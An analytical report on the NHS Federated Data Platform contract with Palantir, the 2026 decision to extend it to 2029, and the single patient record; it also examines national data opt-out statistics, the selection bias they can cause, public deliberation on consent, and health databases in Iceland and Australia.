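### An evaluation that arrives too late

An independent evaluation should eventually give a better answer. Digital Health's *Imperial College Projects wins contract to evaluate FDP* (2026) reports that NHS England awarded the £700,000 contract in February, for three years' work starting in March. The tender covered value for money and whether the platform had met its objectives. *The test that comes too late*, a blog post by thomaster, gives April 2029 as the date of the final report. According to the same post, the researchers plan to account for seasonal changes, differences between hospitals and concurrent NHS programmes.

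Ben Coleman asked at the June hearing whether this timetable meant that officials had already decided to keep Palantir. Scobie suspected that awarding the evaluation contract had simply taken longer than planned. Bhayat said NHS England had made no assumption about an extension and was carrying out a separate commercial review to inform the decision. Such a review can establish whether a supplier has met its obligations, but it cannot replace evidence on whether patients are better off.

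After the watchdog's inquiry, NHS England said it was prioritising the scheduling and discharge tools in the evaluation and would invite the Health Foundation's analysts to contribute. Early results on these tools could still help ministers choose the next supplier.

### Two committees oppose the contract

The campaign against the platform began well before the hearings. The health campaign group Medact wrote *Palantir Briefing March 2026* (2026) for NHS boards and local councillors. The briefing argued that trusts had more suitable alternatives and could still refuse to adopt the platform. By July, two committees of MPs wanted the government to end the contract.

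The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported first, on 3 June. The committee's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) summarises its recommendation to use the 2027 break clause, then either build a replacement within the public sector or find a British supplier. The Doctors' Association UK's *MPs’ warning over Palantir’s NHS contract welcomed* adds that the committee wanted a fully costed exit plan by the end of 2026.

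Much of the committee's argument was that relying on a few American companies could leave British public services "at the mercy" of foreign actors. It named Microsoft and Amazon as well as Palantir. By this reasoning, replacing Palantir would only partly solve the problem, because Amazon hosts the platform.

The committee also objected to Palantir's other work. Good Law Project's *MPs call for government to kick Palantir out of the NHS* quotes the committee's finding of "a clear mismatch with UK values". The committee cited the company's contracts with the American military and immigration services, its political manifesto and co-founder Peter Thiel's hostility to the NHS. According to Dawn's *MPs urge London to end contract with AI firm* (2026), the committee said its conclusions were "not ideologically motivated". That claim is hard to reconcile with the passage on values, although the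 argument about dependence would hold without that passage.

The Health and Social Care Committee wrote to Gill on 9 July, three weeks after hearing from her, to urge the government to drop Palantir's platform. Health Tech World's *MPs urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform* (2026) reports that the MPs thought "serious mistrust" of the company could deter patients from sharing their data. Healthcare Management's *Government urged to drop Palantir's Federated Data Platform* reports that they also cited NHS England's acknowledgement that it lacked evidence for the claimed benefits, and argued that other tools could do the same or similar work.

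### Whether a supplier's reputation should count

Gill replied that the NHS could not choose suppliers according to "political preference or opinion" and had to consider capability, value for money and compliance with the law. She said a proven breach of British or international law should affect a decision, but allegations should not. She emphasised that the NHS controlled the data and that most of Palantir's partners on the contract were British companies.

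Hansard's *Palantir* (2026) records a similar position in the House of Lords, where a minister said on 29 June that departments awarded contracts only where a company met the requirements and no grounds for exclusion applied. Responding to the science committee, a government spokesperson quoted in Healthcare Management's *MPs urge Government to cancel Palantir's NHS contract* said the platform was joining up care and speeding up cancer diagnoses, and that the government was acting to reduce its reliance on any single technology supplier.

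Gill's rule is sensible, since if ministers could reject a company because they disliked its founders, a later government could do the same to a supplier with different politics. But the health committee was concerned with whether the platform would work, which the rule does not address. If patients withhold information or doctors avoid the software because they distrust its supplier, the NHS gets less for its money, whether or not the distrust is fair.

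Layla Moran, the committee's chair, told Gill that some clinicians were choosing not to use the platform because Palantir ran it. Gill denied this and pointed to the 139 trusts where it was live. Moran replied that both could be true. A trust's board can adopt a system that many of its doctors dislike, so the number of trusts is weak evidence of what staff think.

Jen Craft, another member of the committee, cited a *Guardian* report apparently based on a freedom of information request. According to the report, officials had privately warned the previous Health Secretary that Palantir's public profile would make it harder to expand the platform and to persuade local areas to include GP data. Bhayat accepted that part of the population had "some feelings on the supplier", but said that NHS England was concentrating on helping organisations use what they had.

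Coleman also raised newspaper reports of links between senior health officials and companies in or around the Palantir consortium. Gill said she understood that none of the people named had taken part in awarding the contract, and that she expected officials to declare any conflict of interest. Powell notes that NHS England and Palantir both maintain the procurement was competitive.

In October Byrne gave ministers formal advice on the decision in a letter to James Frith, the health innovation minister. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Frith had linked mistrust of Palantir to a rise in opt-outs. Byrne had also published advice on public concerns in August 2023, before the award, in the National Data Guardian's *The NHS Federated Data Platform* (2023).

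The National Data Guardian's *NDG advises minister on public and professional trust in the FDP* (2026) summarises the letter, in which Byrne advised Frith to give trust "substantial weight" when judging suppliers of health data systems. She also wanted objective evidence of the platform's benefits and limitations, a culture open to challenge, and consideration of open standards and open-source technology. Her advice on trust contradicted Gill's suggestion in June that concerns about the company could be set aside, but she did not recommend ending or extending the contract.

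### The decision of 16 November

By early November, according to *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract* (Marsden, 2026), ministers planned to extend the deal despite objections from MPs and medics. The *Financial Times* had reported that a review found it impractical to replace Palantir within four months. Hegarty, speaking for Foxglove, replied that there was no need to do it that quickly because the contract allowed a handover period of up to two years. Yvette Cooper, by then the Health Secretary, would not tell the health committee what she had decided, but stressed the importance of "sovereignty" in NHS technology.

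Frith announced the decision to MPs on 16 November. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that Palantir will run the platform until 2029. The government will start buying a replacement in the second half of 2027 and expects the process to take 18 months. The government will favour open standards and systems that work together, and wants more room for British technology, but foreign companies will be able to bid. Frith called the two extra years "a bridge, not the destination". He did not say whether Palantir could compete for the next contract.

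Palantir called the decision "good news for patients and for the NHS" and said it would invest more in Britain. Campaigners were divided. Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) celebrated the contract's end date of March 2029 and said the transition would begin in January. Hegarty's *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (2026) was less positive, pointing out that ministers could have ended the contract but chose to continue it for two more years.

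Hegarty's description is closer to the legal position. The contract would otherwise have expired in March 2027, so announcing the new end date also meant extending it. Good Law Project expects British firms to replace Palantir, but the terms Stan reports do not guarantee this. A foreign company could win, and Frith had not ruled out Palantir itself.

Refusing the extension might not have removed Palantir any sooner. If the contract had expired in March 2027 and NHS England had used the full two years of support, the company could still have been running the platform in March 2029. The main difference is when the search for a replacement begins. The committees wanted ministers to commit to leaving in 2026, whereas Frith's timetable allows up to a year before procurement starts. During that time officials could test an exit and write open standards, but trusts could also build more of their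 daily work on Palantir's software.

The new timetable is also tight. An 18-month procurement that begins in July 2027 would end around January 2029, two months before the contract expires. One that begins in December 2027 would end around June 2029, after the contract expires. In either case, Palantir would probably have to keep the platform running while trusts moved to a new system.

Imperial's final report, due in April 2029, would come after the contract's end date and perhaps after the choice of the next supplier. The government will therefore need earlier findings if it wants the evaluation to influence what it buys.

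### The single patient record

Unlike the FDP, the single patient record would include GP records. Pulse's *Government urged to end Palantir contract before single patient record is developed* explains that, under the Health Bill, it would combine them with hospital and social care data. An emergency department doctor treating the woman with heart failure could see her GP's prescriptions and the cardiologist's notes in one place. Unless the system prevented it, staff there could also see something she had told her GP in confidence 20 years earlier.

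GPs could lose much of their current control over who sees a record. If ministers lift the duty of confidentiality for the new record, a practice might no longer be able to cite that duty as a reason not to share. Regulations made under the bill would determine much of what practices had to supply and to whom. Some GPs complained that OpenSAFELY gave them responsibility without control, and that complaint would apply more strongly to a compulsory national record.

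Neither of the existing opt-outs would let patients keep their GP notes out of the new record, because the record is mainly for direct care. Patients would need a new right to object. If officials later used the record for planning or research, they would also have to decide how the existing opt-outs applied to those uses.

At the June hearing, Craft asked what the government would do differently on privacy after the FDP. Gill said work on data privacy had not started and "we do not know what it will look like", although officials had begun to draft some principles. Rob Thompson, the health department's chief digital officer, said they would take a "very, very good look" at opting in and out. He considered the single patient record a different technical and social problem from the FDP, because it concerns each patient's clinical history rather than the running of hospitals.

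Access rules will matter more for this record than for the integration tenant, which had 36 supplier engineers. Thousands of doctors and nurses might need to open a patient's record quickly, and an emergency department cannot wait for a committee to approve each request. The system would therefore depend heavily on staff knowing that someone would detect misuse afterwards. NHS England checked its own logs in the tenant. If the bill transfers NHS England's data functions to the Secretary of State, the department could end up auditing access to a system it controls, unless Parliament requires an outside auditor.

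The choice of supplier is also undecided. The science committee wanted the government to use British-owned and British-based companies for the record wherever possible. Gill told the health committee that she wanted a British company to come forward, but Thompson said that nothing prevented Palantir from bidding. Craft asked whether Palantir's involvement could drive so many patients to opt out that the government would have to exclude the company. Neither witness said what level of opt-outs would be too high.

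The question became more pressing in November, when the *Guardian* reported that Palantir had lobbied for GP records to be included. A supplier has a commercial interest in a larger system, and GP records would also make the platform more useful to hospitals. But for many patients these are the most private records the NHS holds, and both earlier attempts to collect them nationally had failed.

PoliticsHome's *The single patient record must have trust built into it* (2026), an opinion article published on 1 December, argues that the record's success depends on writing trust, open standards, patient rights and usable data into the bill. Parliament had not yet passed the bill, so MPs and peers could still put rules on access, auditing and objections into the Act. If they left these rules to regulations, Parliament could normally accept or reject the regulations but not amend them.

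## What opt-out rates show, 2014 to 2026

In August 2026, while ministers were still deciding whether to keep Palantir, health innovation minister James Frith wrote to the Health and Social Care Committee about the Federated Data Platform (FDP). The committee published his letter on 2 September as *Correspondence from Minister Frith* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients*, Frith warned that mistrust of the company could make patients less willing to share data and was weakening health professionals' support for the platform.

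Frith counted about 20,000 extra national data opt-outs when the NHS announced the platform in 2023, and about 60,000 in the four months before his letter. For comparison, he wrote that the 2021 GP data scheme had pushed the opt-out rate from below 1% of the population to above 5%. The official figures contradict his claim that the rate started below 1%. They are also a poorer measure of trust than ministers and campaigners tend to assume.

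### The published series

No official figures exist for 2014 or 2015, when the reaction to care.data was strongest, because the HSCIC, NHS Digital's predecessor, had not yet collected the objections from GP practices. The HSCIC published its first count in April 2016. Its *Care Information Choices, May 2016* put Type 2 objections, the forerunners of the national data opt-out, at 2.2% of patients. medConfidential's *Opt out rates over time*, a campaigners' briefing from November 2025, gives the exact number as 1,228,832.

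By March 2018 the opt-out rate was 2.4%, or roughly 1.4 million people, according to NHS Digital's *Care Information Choices, England* (2018). NHS Digital converted these objections into national data opt-outs that May and, according to its *Read more about the collection and conversion of type 2 opt-outs*, continued converting new ones from GP practices until 11 October. Its *National Data Opt-out, August 2018* (2018) gives a total of 1,613,672. Much of the increase since March probably came from 150,000 older objections that the software supplier TPP had failed to send on, so the increase is a poor measure of opinion in 2018.

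The largest change came in June 2021, after NHS Digital announced its second attempt to collect GP records. Its *National Data Opt-out, July 2021* records 1,275,153 more opt-outs in one month. *National Data Opt-out, August 2021* shows a much smaller rise in July, and by NHS England's *National Data Opt-out, May 2023* the rate was barely changing.

| Date | Type of opt-out | Number | Share of GP patients |
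|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | Type 2 | 1,228,832 | 2.2% |
| March 2018 | Type 2 | About 1.4 million | 2.4% |
| August 2018 | National | 1,613,672 | Not stated |
| 1 June 2021 | National | 1,757,764 | 2.89% |
| 1 July 2021 | National | 3,032,917 | 4.97% |
| 1 August 2021 | National | 3,206,023 | 5.25% |
| 1 May 2023 | National | 3,342,755 | 5.35% |
| November 2024 | National | 3,619,104 | 5.40% |
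| 31 May 2026 | National | Not stated | 5.62% |

NHS England calculates the current opt-out rate by dividing the number of living people with an opt-out by the number of patients registered with a GP, according to its *National Data Opt-Out open data dashboard*. Its November 2024 figures of 3.6 million people and 5.4% of patients do not fit this method, because they imply 67 million registered patients and only about 62 million were registered in 2023. The likely explanation is that an opt-out stays on the central system after the person dies, so the total includes dead people and the rate does not.

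The series also has a break in June 2020, when NHS Digital changed its method. medConfidential says that opt-outs fell between March 2019 and June 2020, and cites this as a sign that patients accepted the pandemic collection of GP data. Patients may well have accepted it, but the new method could explain the fall.

Small changes since 2024 also need caution. medConfidential gives a rate of 5.6% for March 2025 and 5.36% for that November, which would mean a fall of about 150,000 people that nobody seems to have noticed. Rounding or the treatment of deaths could explain a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points. Frith's figure of 60,000, about 0.1% of patients, cannot simply be added to the 5.62% recorded on 31 May 2026, because his four months began in late April and the May figure already includes part of the rise.

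### Checking the minister's comparison

The official rate was 2.89% at the start of June 2021, and no national figure published since 2016 has been below 2.2%. The rate then nearly doubled, to more than 5%. Frith was right that it passed 5%, but his figures imply that it rose at least fivefold. Officials may have left out the objections that NHS Digital converted in 2018. medConfidential's starting figure of 2.2% is also too low, because that was the rate five years earlier.

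Frith's error makes the 2026 increase look smaller by comparison than it was, but the correct figures still support his view that it was small. About 21 times as many people opted out in June 2021 alone as in the four months he described.

A more serious problem is that the national data opt-out does not currently remove anyone from the FDP. A patient who opted out because of Palantir removed her records from some medical research but not from the platform, so the dispute over this hospital software has so far harmed researchers. Frith warned that the government might not achieve the benefits of its 10 Year Health Plan if patients stopped sharing data.

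The opt-out rate does not include direct objections to the platform. *Palantir NHS data platform* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 44,000 people had filed legal objections under data protection law by the end of September. Some of them may also have opted out, so the two numbers cannot be added.

A similar mismatch occurred in 2021, when only a Type 1 opt-out would have kept a patient's GP record out of the new collection. medConfidential estimates that Type 1 opt-outs rose by about a quarter that year, from 2.59% to 3.3% of patients, while national opt-outs more than doubled. But its starting figure again dates from 2016. GP records contained 1,461,877 Type 1 codes in May 2016 and 1,846,250 in March 2018, compared with about 2 million in March 2025, so most of the increase came before the 2021 scheme, although the early counts may include some patients twice. Many people worried about their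 GP records seem to have chosen the opt-out that was easier to find.

### Who opted out in 2021

Tazare and colleagues used public NHS data to study the June 2021 surge in opt-outs. They compared opt-out rates at the end of May and the end of June by age, sex and area, then matched the postcodes of 6,570 GP practices to an official index of deprivation. They counted 1,339,862 new opt-outs and found that the opt-out rate rose from 2.77% to 4.97%. Their starting figure is slightly lower than NHS Digital's, probably because they took it from a weekly count a few days earlier.

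The increase was greatest among people of working age:

| Age | End of May 2021 | End of June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 1.25% | 1.38% |
| 20–29 | 2.88% | 5.70% |
| 30–39 | 3.15% | 6.37% |
| 40–49 | 2.89% | 6.04% |
| 50–59 | 2.80% | 5.82% |
| 60–69 | 3.18% | 5.77% |
| 70–79 | 4.04% | 5.48% |
| 90 and over | 2.53% | 2.77% |

People in their seventies were the most likely to have opted out in May, but by the end of June people in their thirties were. The age pattern in May was similar to that in 2017, so Tazare and colleagues attribute the change to the new scheme. Women were more likely to opt out than men, and the gap widened as women's rate rose from 3.02% to 5.53% and men's from 2.51% to 4.41%.

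Differences between places were larger still. At the end of June the rate was 2.31% in Doncaster and 11.35% in Oldham. Opt-outs more than tripled in Leicester that month but rose by only 14% in Blackpool, where many people had presumably opted out already.

Part of this variation reflects what GP practices did. Before the surge, 1% of practices held 16% of all opt-outs, according to *National Data Opt-Out updated figures* (2021), a summary of official data by the patient group use MY data. Tazare and colleagues cite a study of the 2017 figures which suggested that a few practices had opted patients out by default. medConfidential disputes this, pointing out that the total kept rising after the NHS wrote in 2018 to everyone aged 13 or over whose objection it had converted. If practices had opted out thousands of people without asking, it argues, some should have opted back in after getting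 the letter. The argument is reasonable, but many people ignore official letters. medConfidential itself suspects that some Type 1 opt-outs are now set by default, and reports that fewer than ten practices hold a tenth of all Type 1 opt-outs.

The evidence on deprivation is mixed. Tazare and colleagues found no clear relationship between a practice's opt-out rate and the deprivation of its area. Hutchings (2023), in *Questions of trust?*, a Nuffield Trust blog post, found that the rate was about a third higher in the least deprived areas than in the most deprived. NHS North East and North Cumbria also describes opt-outs as more common among affluent and educated people. Hutchings used later figures that group opt-outs by small area. Her method is probably better at detecting a moderate difference, because a practice's postcode is a poor guide to the deprivation of patients who live several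 streets away. medConfidential calls the same official data "broadly flat", which is hard to reconcile with a gap of a third.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that Tazare and colleagues could not see which illnesses the people who opted out had. They also could not analyse age, sex and place together, and they had no ethnicity data, although the 2017 study had found more opt-outs among Black patients than among White or Asian patients.

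### What people think they have chosen

Understanding Patient Data surveyed 1,279 UK adults in May 2026, and 27% thought they had opted out. The official opt-out rate on 31 May was 5.62%. The difference is too large to be explained by sampling error, which would be about 2.5 percentage points either way in a random sample of this size.

Some of the gap arises because the two figures measure different things. The official rate covers patients of all ages in England who have one particular choice recorded on a central system. The survey covered people aged 16 and over across the UK and recorded what they believed. Few children have opted out, so in Tazare and colleagues' figures, leaving out everyone under 20 raises the June 2021 rate from 4.97% to 5.8%. Some survey respondents may also have been thinking of a Type 1 opt-out.

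These differences don't fully explain why more people say they have opted out than have done so. Even if nobody had both opt-outs, only about 10% of adults in England would have either. Roughly one adult in six therefore seems to believe mistakenly that they have opted out. They may be remembering a hospital consent form, a setting in the NHS App or an opt-out they never completed. medConfidential reaches a similar estimate of about 17% from earlier polls.

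Another sign of confusion is that women in the survey were less likely than men to say they had opted out, although official figures show the reverse.

Survey respondents who thought they had opted out were more likely than respondents overall to support using patient data to develop digital tools (42% compared with 35%) and to be confident that the NHS had strong protections (64% compared with 52%). Understanding Patient Data concludes that opting out reflects caution and a wish for control more than opposition. This fits the interviews with care.data objectors, who supported research in principle. But most of the survey respondents who thought they had opted out probably had no opt-out on record, so the survey is a better guide to people who believe they are protected than to the 5.62% with a recorded opt-out. Their belief that they have opted out may also explain their confidence.

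The survey reports that 89% of respondents were comfortable with the use of their own data, though for 49% this depended on the situation. It also reports that 41% of "those who feel comfortable" had opted out. This group presumably includes only those who were comfortable without conditions, because 41% of the full 89% would be 36% of all respondents, and only 27% said they had opted out.

### Whether news about Palantir caused the rise

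A third of respondents remembered news about Palantir. Of these, 41% said it had made them more likely to opt out or stay opted out, and 29% said it had not. This difference was statistically significant, unlike those for news about UK Biobank and the single patient record. This is some evidence that the Palantir news worried people in a way the other stories did not.

The 41% is weak evidence of what respondents did next. It amounts to about 14% of all adults, or more than 6 million people if applied to England, but Frith counted 60,000 new opt-outs in four months. Some respondents already believed they had opted out and were saying they would not change their minds. Others may have meant what they said but never filled in the form.

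Other answers in the survey also raise doubts about how people understood the questions. Among those who remembered news about UK Biobank, 43% said it had made them more supportive of the use of patient data, which is a strange response to reports that half a million volunteers' records were for sale. Some respondents may have been describing their general attitude or just agreeing with the statement. If so, the figure for Palantir would be inflated for the same reason.

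Earlier polls had also overstated the likely reaction. Foxglove (2023) described its YouGov research on possible opt-outs from the platform as "terrifying", and Good Law Project says that nearly half of adults in England would opt out of Palantir's software if they could. The 2023 announcement produced about 20,000 national opt-outs, or 0.03% of patients. These figures are not quite comparable, because poll respondents were answering a question about an opt-out that the NHS does not offer.

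The timing of opt-outs is better evidence. Understanding Patient Data's *Health data in the headlines* (2026), a study by the communications consultancy Portland, found that the opt-out rate was broadly stable in 2025, then spiked visibly in May and June 2026. Portland counted 40 articles about Palantir and the platform in 2025 and 203 in the first half of 2026. The spikes coincided with reports that Palantir's engineers could see identifiable data.

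They also coincided with the aftermath of the UK Biobank incident and an argument about digital identity cards. Portland describes only a correlation. Articles about consent and opting out tripled between mid-April and June, so the coverage may have contributed partly by telling people that they could opt out. Frith attributed the rise to media interest, not to anything the programme had done. News about Palantir probably contributed to the rise, but nobody has shown how much.

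### How missing patients distort a statistic

An organisation that has to apply the national data opt-out removes the whole record of each patient who has opted out before it releases the data. This can cause selection bias, an error that arises when the people missing from a study differ from those who remain. Losing 5% of patients at random does little harm to most studies.

Suppose 2% of a million patients have a condition that some prefer to keep private. In the first case below, 10% of patients with the condition and 5.5% of everyone else opt out, for a total of 5.6%, close to the official rate. In the second, 40% and 26.7% opt out, for a total of 27%, which would be the rate if everyone who thought they had opted out had done so.

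| | All patients | Left after 5.6% opt out | Left after 27% opt out |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the condition | 20,000 | 18,000 | 12,000 |
| Without it | 980,000 | 926,100 | 718,340 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 944,100 | 730,340 |
| Measured prevalence | 2.00% | 1.91% | 1.64% |

For the first case, the calculation is:

measured prevalence = (0.02 × 0.90) ÷ (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.945) = 1.91%

In a country of 57 million people, planners would underestimate the number of patients by about 53,000 if they relied on the first result and by about 203,000 if they relied on the second. If the two groups opted out at the same rate, the measured prevalence would stay at 2% no matter how many people left. The size of the error depends on the difference between the two groups' opt-out rates, which cannot be calculated from the national rate.

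A low national opt-out rate is therefore less reassuring for rare conditions than for common ones. In the first example, the 5.6% of people who opt out outnumber the patients with the condition by nearly three to one, so in theory every one of those patients could have opted out.

Researchers cannot easily correct for this. NHS Digital tells organisations how many patients it has removed from their data, but not which ones, and forbids them to try to find out. The ban is necessary because an opt-out would be of little use if researchers could investigate people who had opted out. But it means a team would not know which of the two situations it was in.

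Opt-outs can also create a false link between two illnesses. Tazare and colleagues illustrate this with anxiety and a rare cancer. Suppose the two are unrelated, and that 5% of people with neither opt out, 10% of people with only one, and 30% of people with both. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of cancer in people with and without anxiety, would be 1 in the full population. Among those who remain, it would be:

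(0.70 × 0.95) ÷ (0.90 × 0.90) = 0.82

A researcher could wrongly conclude that anxious people had 18% lower odds of getting this cancer. With different opt-out rates, the researcher could wrongly conclude that their odds were higher and alarm people with anxiety for no reason.

Even random opt-outs make small effects harder to detect. Tazare and colleagues imagine a study of 10 million adults designed to detect a rise in a cancer from 1 case to 1.22 cases per 100,000 people a year. With everyone's data, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. This falls to 78% if 5% opt out and 71% if 20% do. The loss at today's rate is small, and researchers could make up for it by collecting data for a few more weeks, though this would not remove selection bias.

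### Whether opt-outs have harmed research

medConfidential argues that opt-outs have had "no material effect" on research and that warnings of damage are always hypothetical. It says that officials predicted a catastrophe for England's cancer registry which never came. The pandemic GP dataset excluded patients with Type 1 opt-outs, yet researchers valued it so much that several large studies wanted to use it for other purposes. If the missing patients had spoiled the results, the group argues, researchers would have publicised the problem.

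Tazare and colleagues cite studies showing that data from the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, which excludes patients who have opted out, were broadly representative of the UK by age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation in May 2021. The national opt-out applies only to certain releases of confidential records, so many studies lose no patients to it. OpenSAFELY, for example, normally includes patients with a national opt-out.

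But the evidence from the Datalink predates the surge, and a dataset can match the population by age and sex while missing many people with a particular illness. medConfidential's point about publicity is also weaker than it looks, because researchers cannot report a distortion they cannot detect. Tazare and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot measure harm with the data they have, and do not claim to have found any. Hutchings likewise describes only a risk to representativeness.

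An opt-out rate near 5% has probably done little damage to most large studies, but its effect on research into rare or stigmatised conditions is unknown. NHS England could reduce this uncertainty by publishing anonymous totals for each major diagnosis, with and without patients who have opted out. It receives these patients' hospital records because the national opt-out does not cover data that hospitals must supply by law. The totals would show where the gaps in research data are without revealing who opted out.

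### What the public deliberation recommended

In early 2024, NHS England and the health department commissioned the research agency Thinks Insight & Strategy to run public discussions about health data. The third round covered what choices people should have. NHS England's *Cohort 3* (2025) describes its three parts. In the first, 123 people from Birmingham, Newcastle, Norwich and Oxford began 18 hours of discussion over five sessions, and 106 finished. They heard from doctors, researchers and privacy groups. In the second, researchers interviewed 72 people from groups that earlier research had often missed, including transgender people, sex workers and survivors of domestic abuse. The third was a ten-minute online survey of 2,006 people.

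Most participants in the first two parts wanted to keep an opt-out system and did not ask for opt-in consent. The main group also recommended ending the right to opt out of having data used to plan and improve NHS services, a use that 77% considered acceptable. They saw this as part of a "social contract" in return for free care. About a quarter saw a strong argument against allowing any opt-outs. Participants wanted to keep the right to opt out of research uses, largely because they distrusted the motives of outside companies.

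Their other recommendations would give patients more control:

- Replace the separate opt-outs with one simple system.
- Let people make a single choice or a more detailed one.
- Limit exemptions and explain each of them clearly.
- Remind people from time to time what they have chosen.
- Tell the public about the opt-out, the safeguards and the benefits of using data.

The 72 people in the second part were more sceptical about losing the planning opt-out. Some would accept the loss with strong safeguards, but others wanted to keep the choice because they feared misuse of their records. A majority vote is a poor way to settle this disagreement, because someone hiding from a violent former partner has much more to lose from a leak than most of the workshop participants.

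medConfidential dismisses parts of the exercise as "little more than push polls", meaning surveys designed to steer people towards an answer. It also complains that the organisers excluded patients' full data protection rights from the discussion. The bodies that commissioned the work do stand to gain from the proposal on planning. But officials trying to engineer a convenient result would hardly have asked for narrower exemptions, regular reminders and finer choices, all of which would make their work harder. A fairer criticism is that 77% of the main group is only about 80 people, whose views changed as they learned more. Their conclusions show what an informed public might accept, and the wider public is not yet informed.

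NHS England published the recommendations in October 2025 with a note that they were not government policy. The note was still there when NHS England last edited the report in May 2026, and both existing opt-outs remain in force.

### Why a low rate is weak evidence of consent

An opt-out rate of 5.62% does not show that the other 94% have agreed to share their data unless most of them knew they had a choice. In the May 2026 survey, 36% of respondents did not know they could opt out and another 21% were unsure. Participants in the deliberation also stressed how little they had known beforehand. NHS Digital said the 2021 scheme had exposed a lack of understanding of how the NHS uses identifiable data.

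The 94% also includes people who have tried to refuse, or think they have. Roughly one adult in six mistakenly believes they have opted out, and these people cannot be counted as consenting. People who sent a legal objection about the FDP but never set a national opt-out cannot be counted as consenting either.

Inconvenience also keeps the opt-out rate down. In 2014 a parent could register both kinds of objection for the whole family on one form. Since 2018, according to medConfidential, the same family has needed a paper form for the GP practice, a separate online choice for each person aged 13 or over, and another form sent by post for younger children.

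The opt-out rate is also an inexact measure of opposition, because people can stay opted out through inertia. Many of the 1.2 million people who objected to care.data have probably not thought about it since, and some might now be happy to share their records. A few may never have made the decision themselves, because their practice made it for them.

In June 2021, when the opt-out was prominent in the news, about 1.3 million people opted out and tens of millions did not. This suggests that few people felt strongly enough to act, though it does not show how many of the rest approved. The small rise in opt-outs in 2026 is good evidence that anger about Palantir had not yet led to mass withdrawal from research.

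The deliberation's proposal for reminders would be a much better test of how many patients who have said nothing are content, which neither ministers nor campaigners can know until the NHS tries it. If the NHS wrote to every patient with their recorded choice and a simple way to change it, people who wrongly thought they had opted out could do so, and people who had forgotten opting out could opt back in. medConfidential expects an awareness campaign to push the opt-out rate towards 20%, roughly the share who told earlier pollsters that they had already opted out. However, most participants in the deliberation became more comfortable with the use of data as they learned about it, which suggests the opposite.

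## National health databases in other countries, 1998 to 2026

In December 1998, Iceland passed a law for a national collection of patient records that would include everyone who did not object. NHS England announced a similar plan, care.data, 15 years later. Australia, France and Germany have since built national systems that also include people by default, and a European Union regulation will apply a version of this approach in all member states from 2029.

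### Iceland: one company's licence

deCODE Genetics, a company registered in Delaware and based in Iceland, proposed the country's Health Sector Database as a way to find the genes involved in common diseases. Iceland had a small population, unusually complete family trees and a public health service with long-standing records. The act authorising the database allowed the licence holder to copy information from the whole population's medical records and link it to databases of family and genetic data.

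The government gave deCODE's Icelandic subsidiary the licence in January 2000. It was exclusive and lasted 12 years, according to EBSCO's *Icelandic Genetic Database*. Other researchers would have sent questions to the company and received statistics, without direct access to the records. *Iceland Inc*, an academic critique, argues that such a database might serve deCODE more than the public, and that this undermined the case for presuming patients' consent.

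Hospitals and clinics had to agree before their records went into Iceland's database, but patients did not. Anyone who objected had to notify the Medical Director of Health, initially within six months. Ricki Lewis reports in *Iceland's Public Supports Database, But Scientists Object* that about 9,000 of the country's 270,000 residents (3.3%) had opted out by 17 June 1999. Later accounts put the total at around 20,000, about 7% of the population.

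On paper, the project had plenty of supervision. The data protection authority was responsible for security, a special committee would monitor every query, and an ethics committee would assess the company's research.

A teenager, Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir, challenged these arrangements in court. Her father had died in 1991, when she was six. In February 2000 her guardian asked the Medical Director of Health to keep her father's records out of the database. The director refused a year later because the act let people opt out only for themselves. She took the case to the Supreme Court, which ruled on 27 November 2003.

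In *Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir vs. The State of Iceland* (2003), the Icelandic Supreme Court agreed that Ragnhildur could not opt out on her father's behalf. But it accepted that she had a privacy interest of her own, because his records might reveal inherited traits that she shared. It then considered whether the act protected that interest.

The state relied on one-way encryption, which turns a patient's identity number into a code that nobody can reverse. The judges accepted that this could work. However, the company's plans appeared to encode only the identity number and omit names and exact addresses from the database. The database could still have held a patient's age, municipality, marital status, education and profession alongside a diagnosis. The judges thought these details might be enough to identify someone. For example, they would identify a woman who was the only divorced vet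 in her fifties in a fishing town.

The act repeatedly required that the data be untraceable to individuals, but did not specify how to ensure this. The judges held that monitoring by public bodies could not make up for this omission. *Judgment on the Health Sector Database*, a summary by the data protection authority Persónuvernd, explains that supervisors need clear legal criteria for their decisions. Parliament could not leave the matter to the terms of a licence or to codes of practice, which officials might later change.

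Ragnhildur won her case, and the database was never built. Gertz (2004), in *An analysis of the Icelandic Supreme Court judgement*, calls the ruling a triumph for the project's opponents, but it was probably not the only reason the project failed. The judges noted that work on the database had not started and that there was some doubt that it ever would. The act was still in the statute book in September 2014, according to the consolidated text published by the Icelandic parliament, Althingi (1998).

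By then deCODE had long been using volunteers instead. The company claimed that about 80,000 people, a third of Iceland's adults, had given it DNA samples and medical details for particular studies. Sigurdsson, a critic of the company who quotes this claim, corrects the share to roughly 28%. By the 2020s deCODE had more than 160,000 volunteers, according to EBSCO. Asking for consent therefore did not prevent large-scale research in Iceland. However, volunteers may differ from people who don't volunteer, and few countries are small enough for a company to recruit so much of the population.

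### Australia: a deadline and 2.5 million refusals

Australia's My Health Record is an online summary of a person's health information, mainly for the patient and the staff treating them. It started in 2012 as an opt-in system. The national audit office, ANAO, reports that the government spent A$1.15 billion on this and other digital health infrastructure between 2012 and 2016, then another A$374.2 million to keep the system running and make it opt-out.

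Australian officials had reasons to expect little resistance. According to a Senate inquiry report, an earlier government review had concluded from experience abroad that few people might opt out if the system was secure. The health department then tested opt-in and opt-out models at four sites in 2016. In the opt-out trials, about 2% of people refused a record.

The national opt-out period opened on 16 July 2018 and was due to last three months. The Australian Digital Health Agency was in charge. Its chief executive, Tim Kelsey, had previously run care.data.

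Within days the argument had turned to police access. The law allowed the agency to give records to law enforcement bodies without a court order if it reasonably believed this was necessary. The agency also kept cancelled records for decades, although nobody could use them for treatment. The government promised to change both rules, and in November Parliament passed amendments that required a court order for police access and made the agency permanently delete a record when its owner cancelled it.

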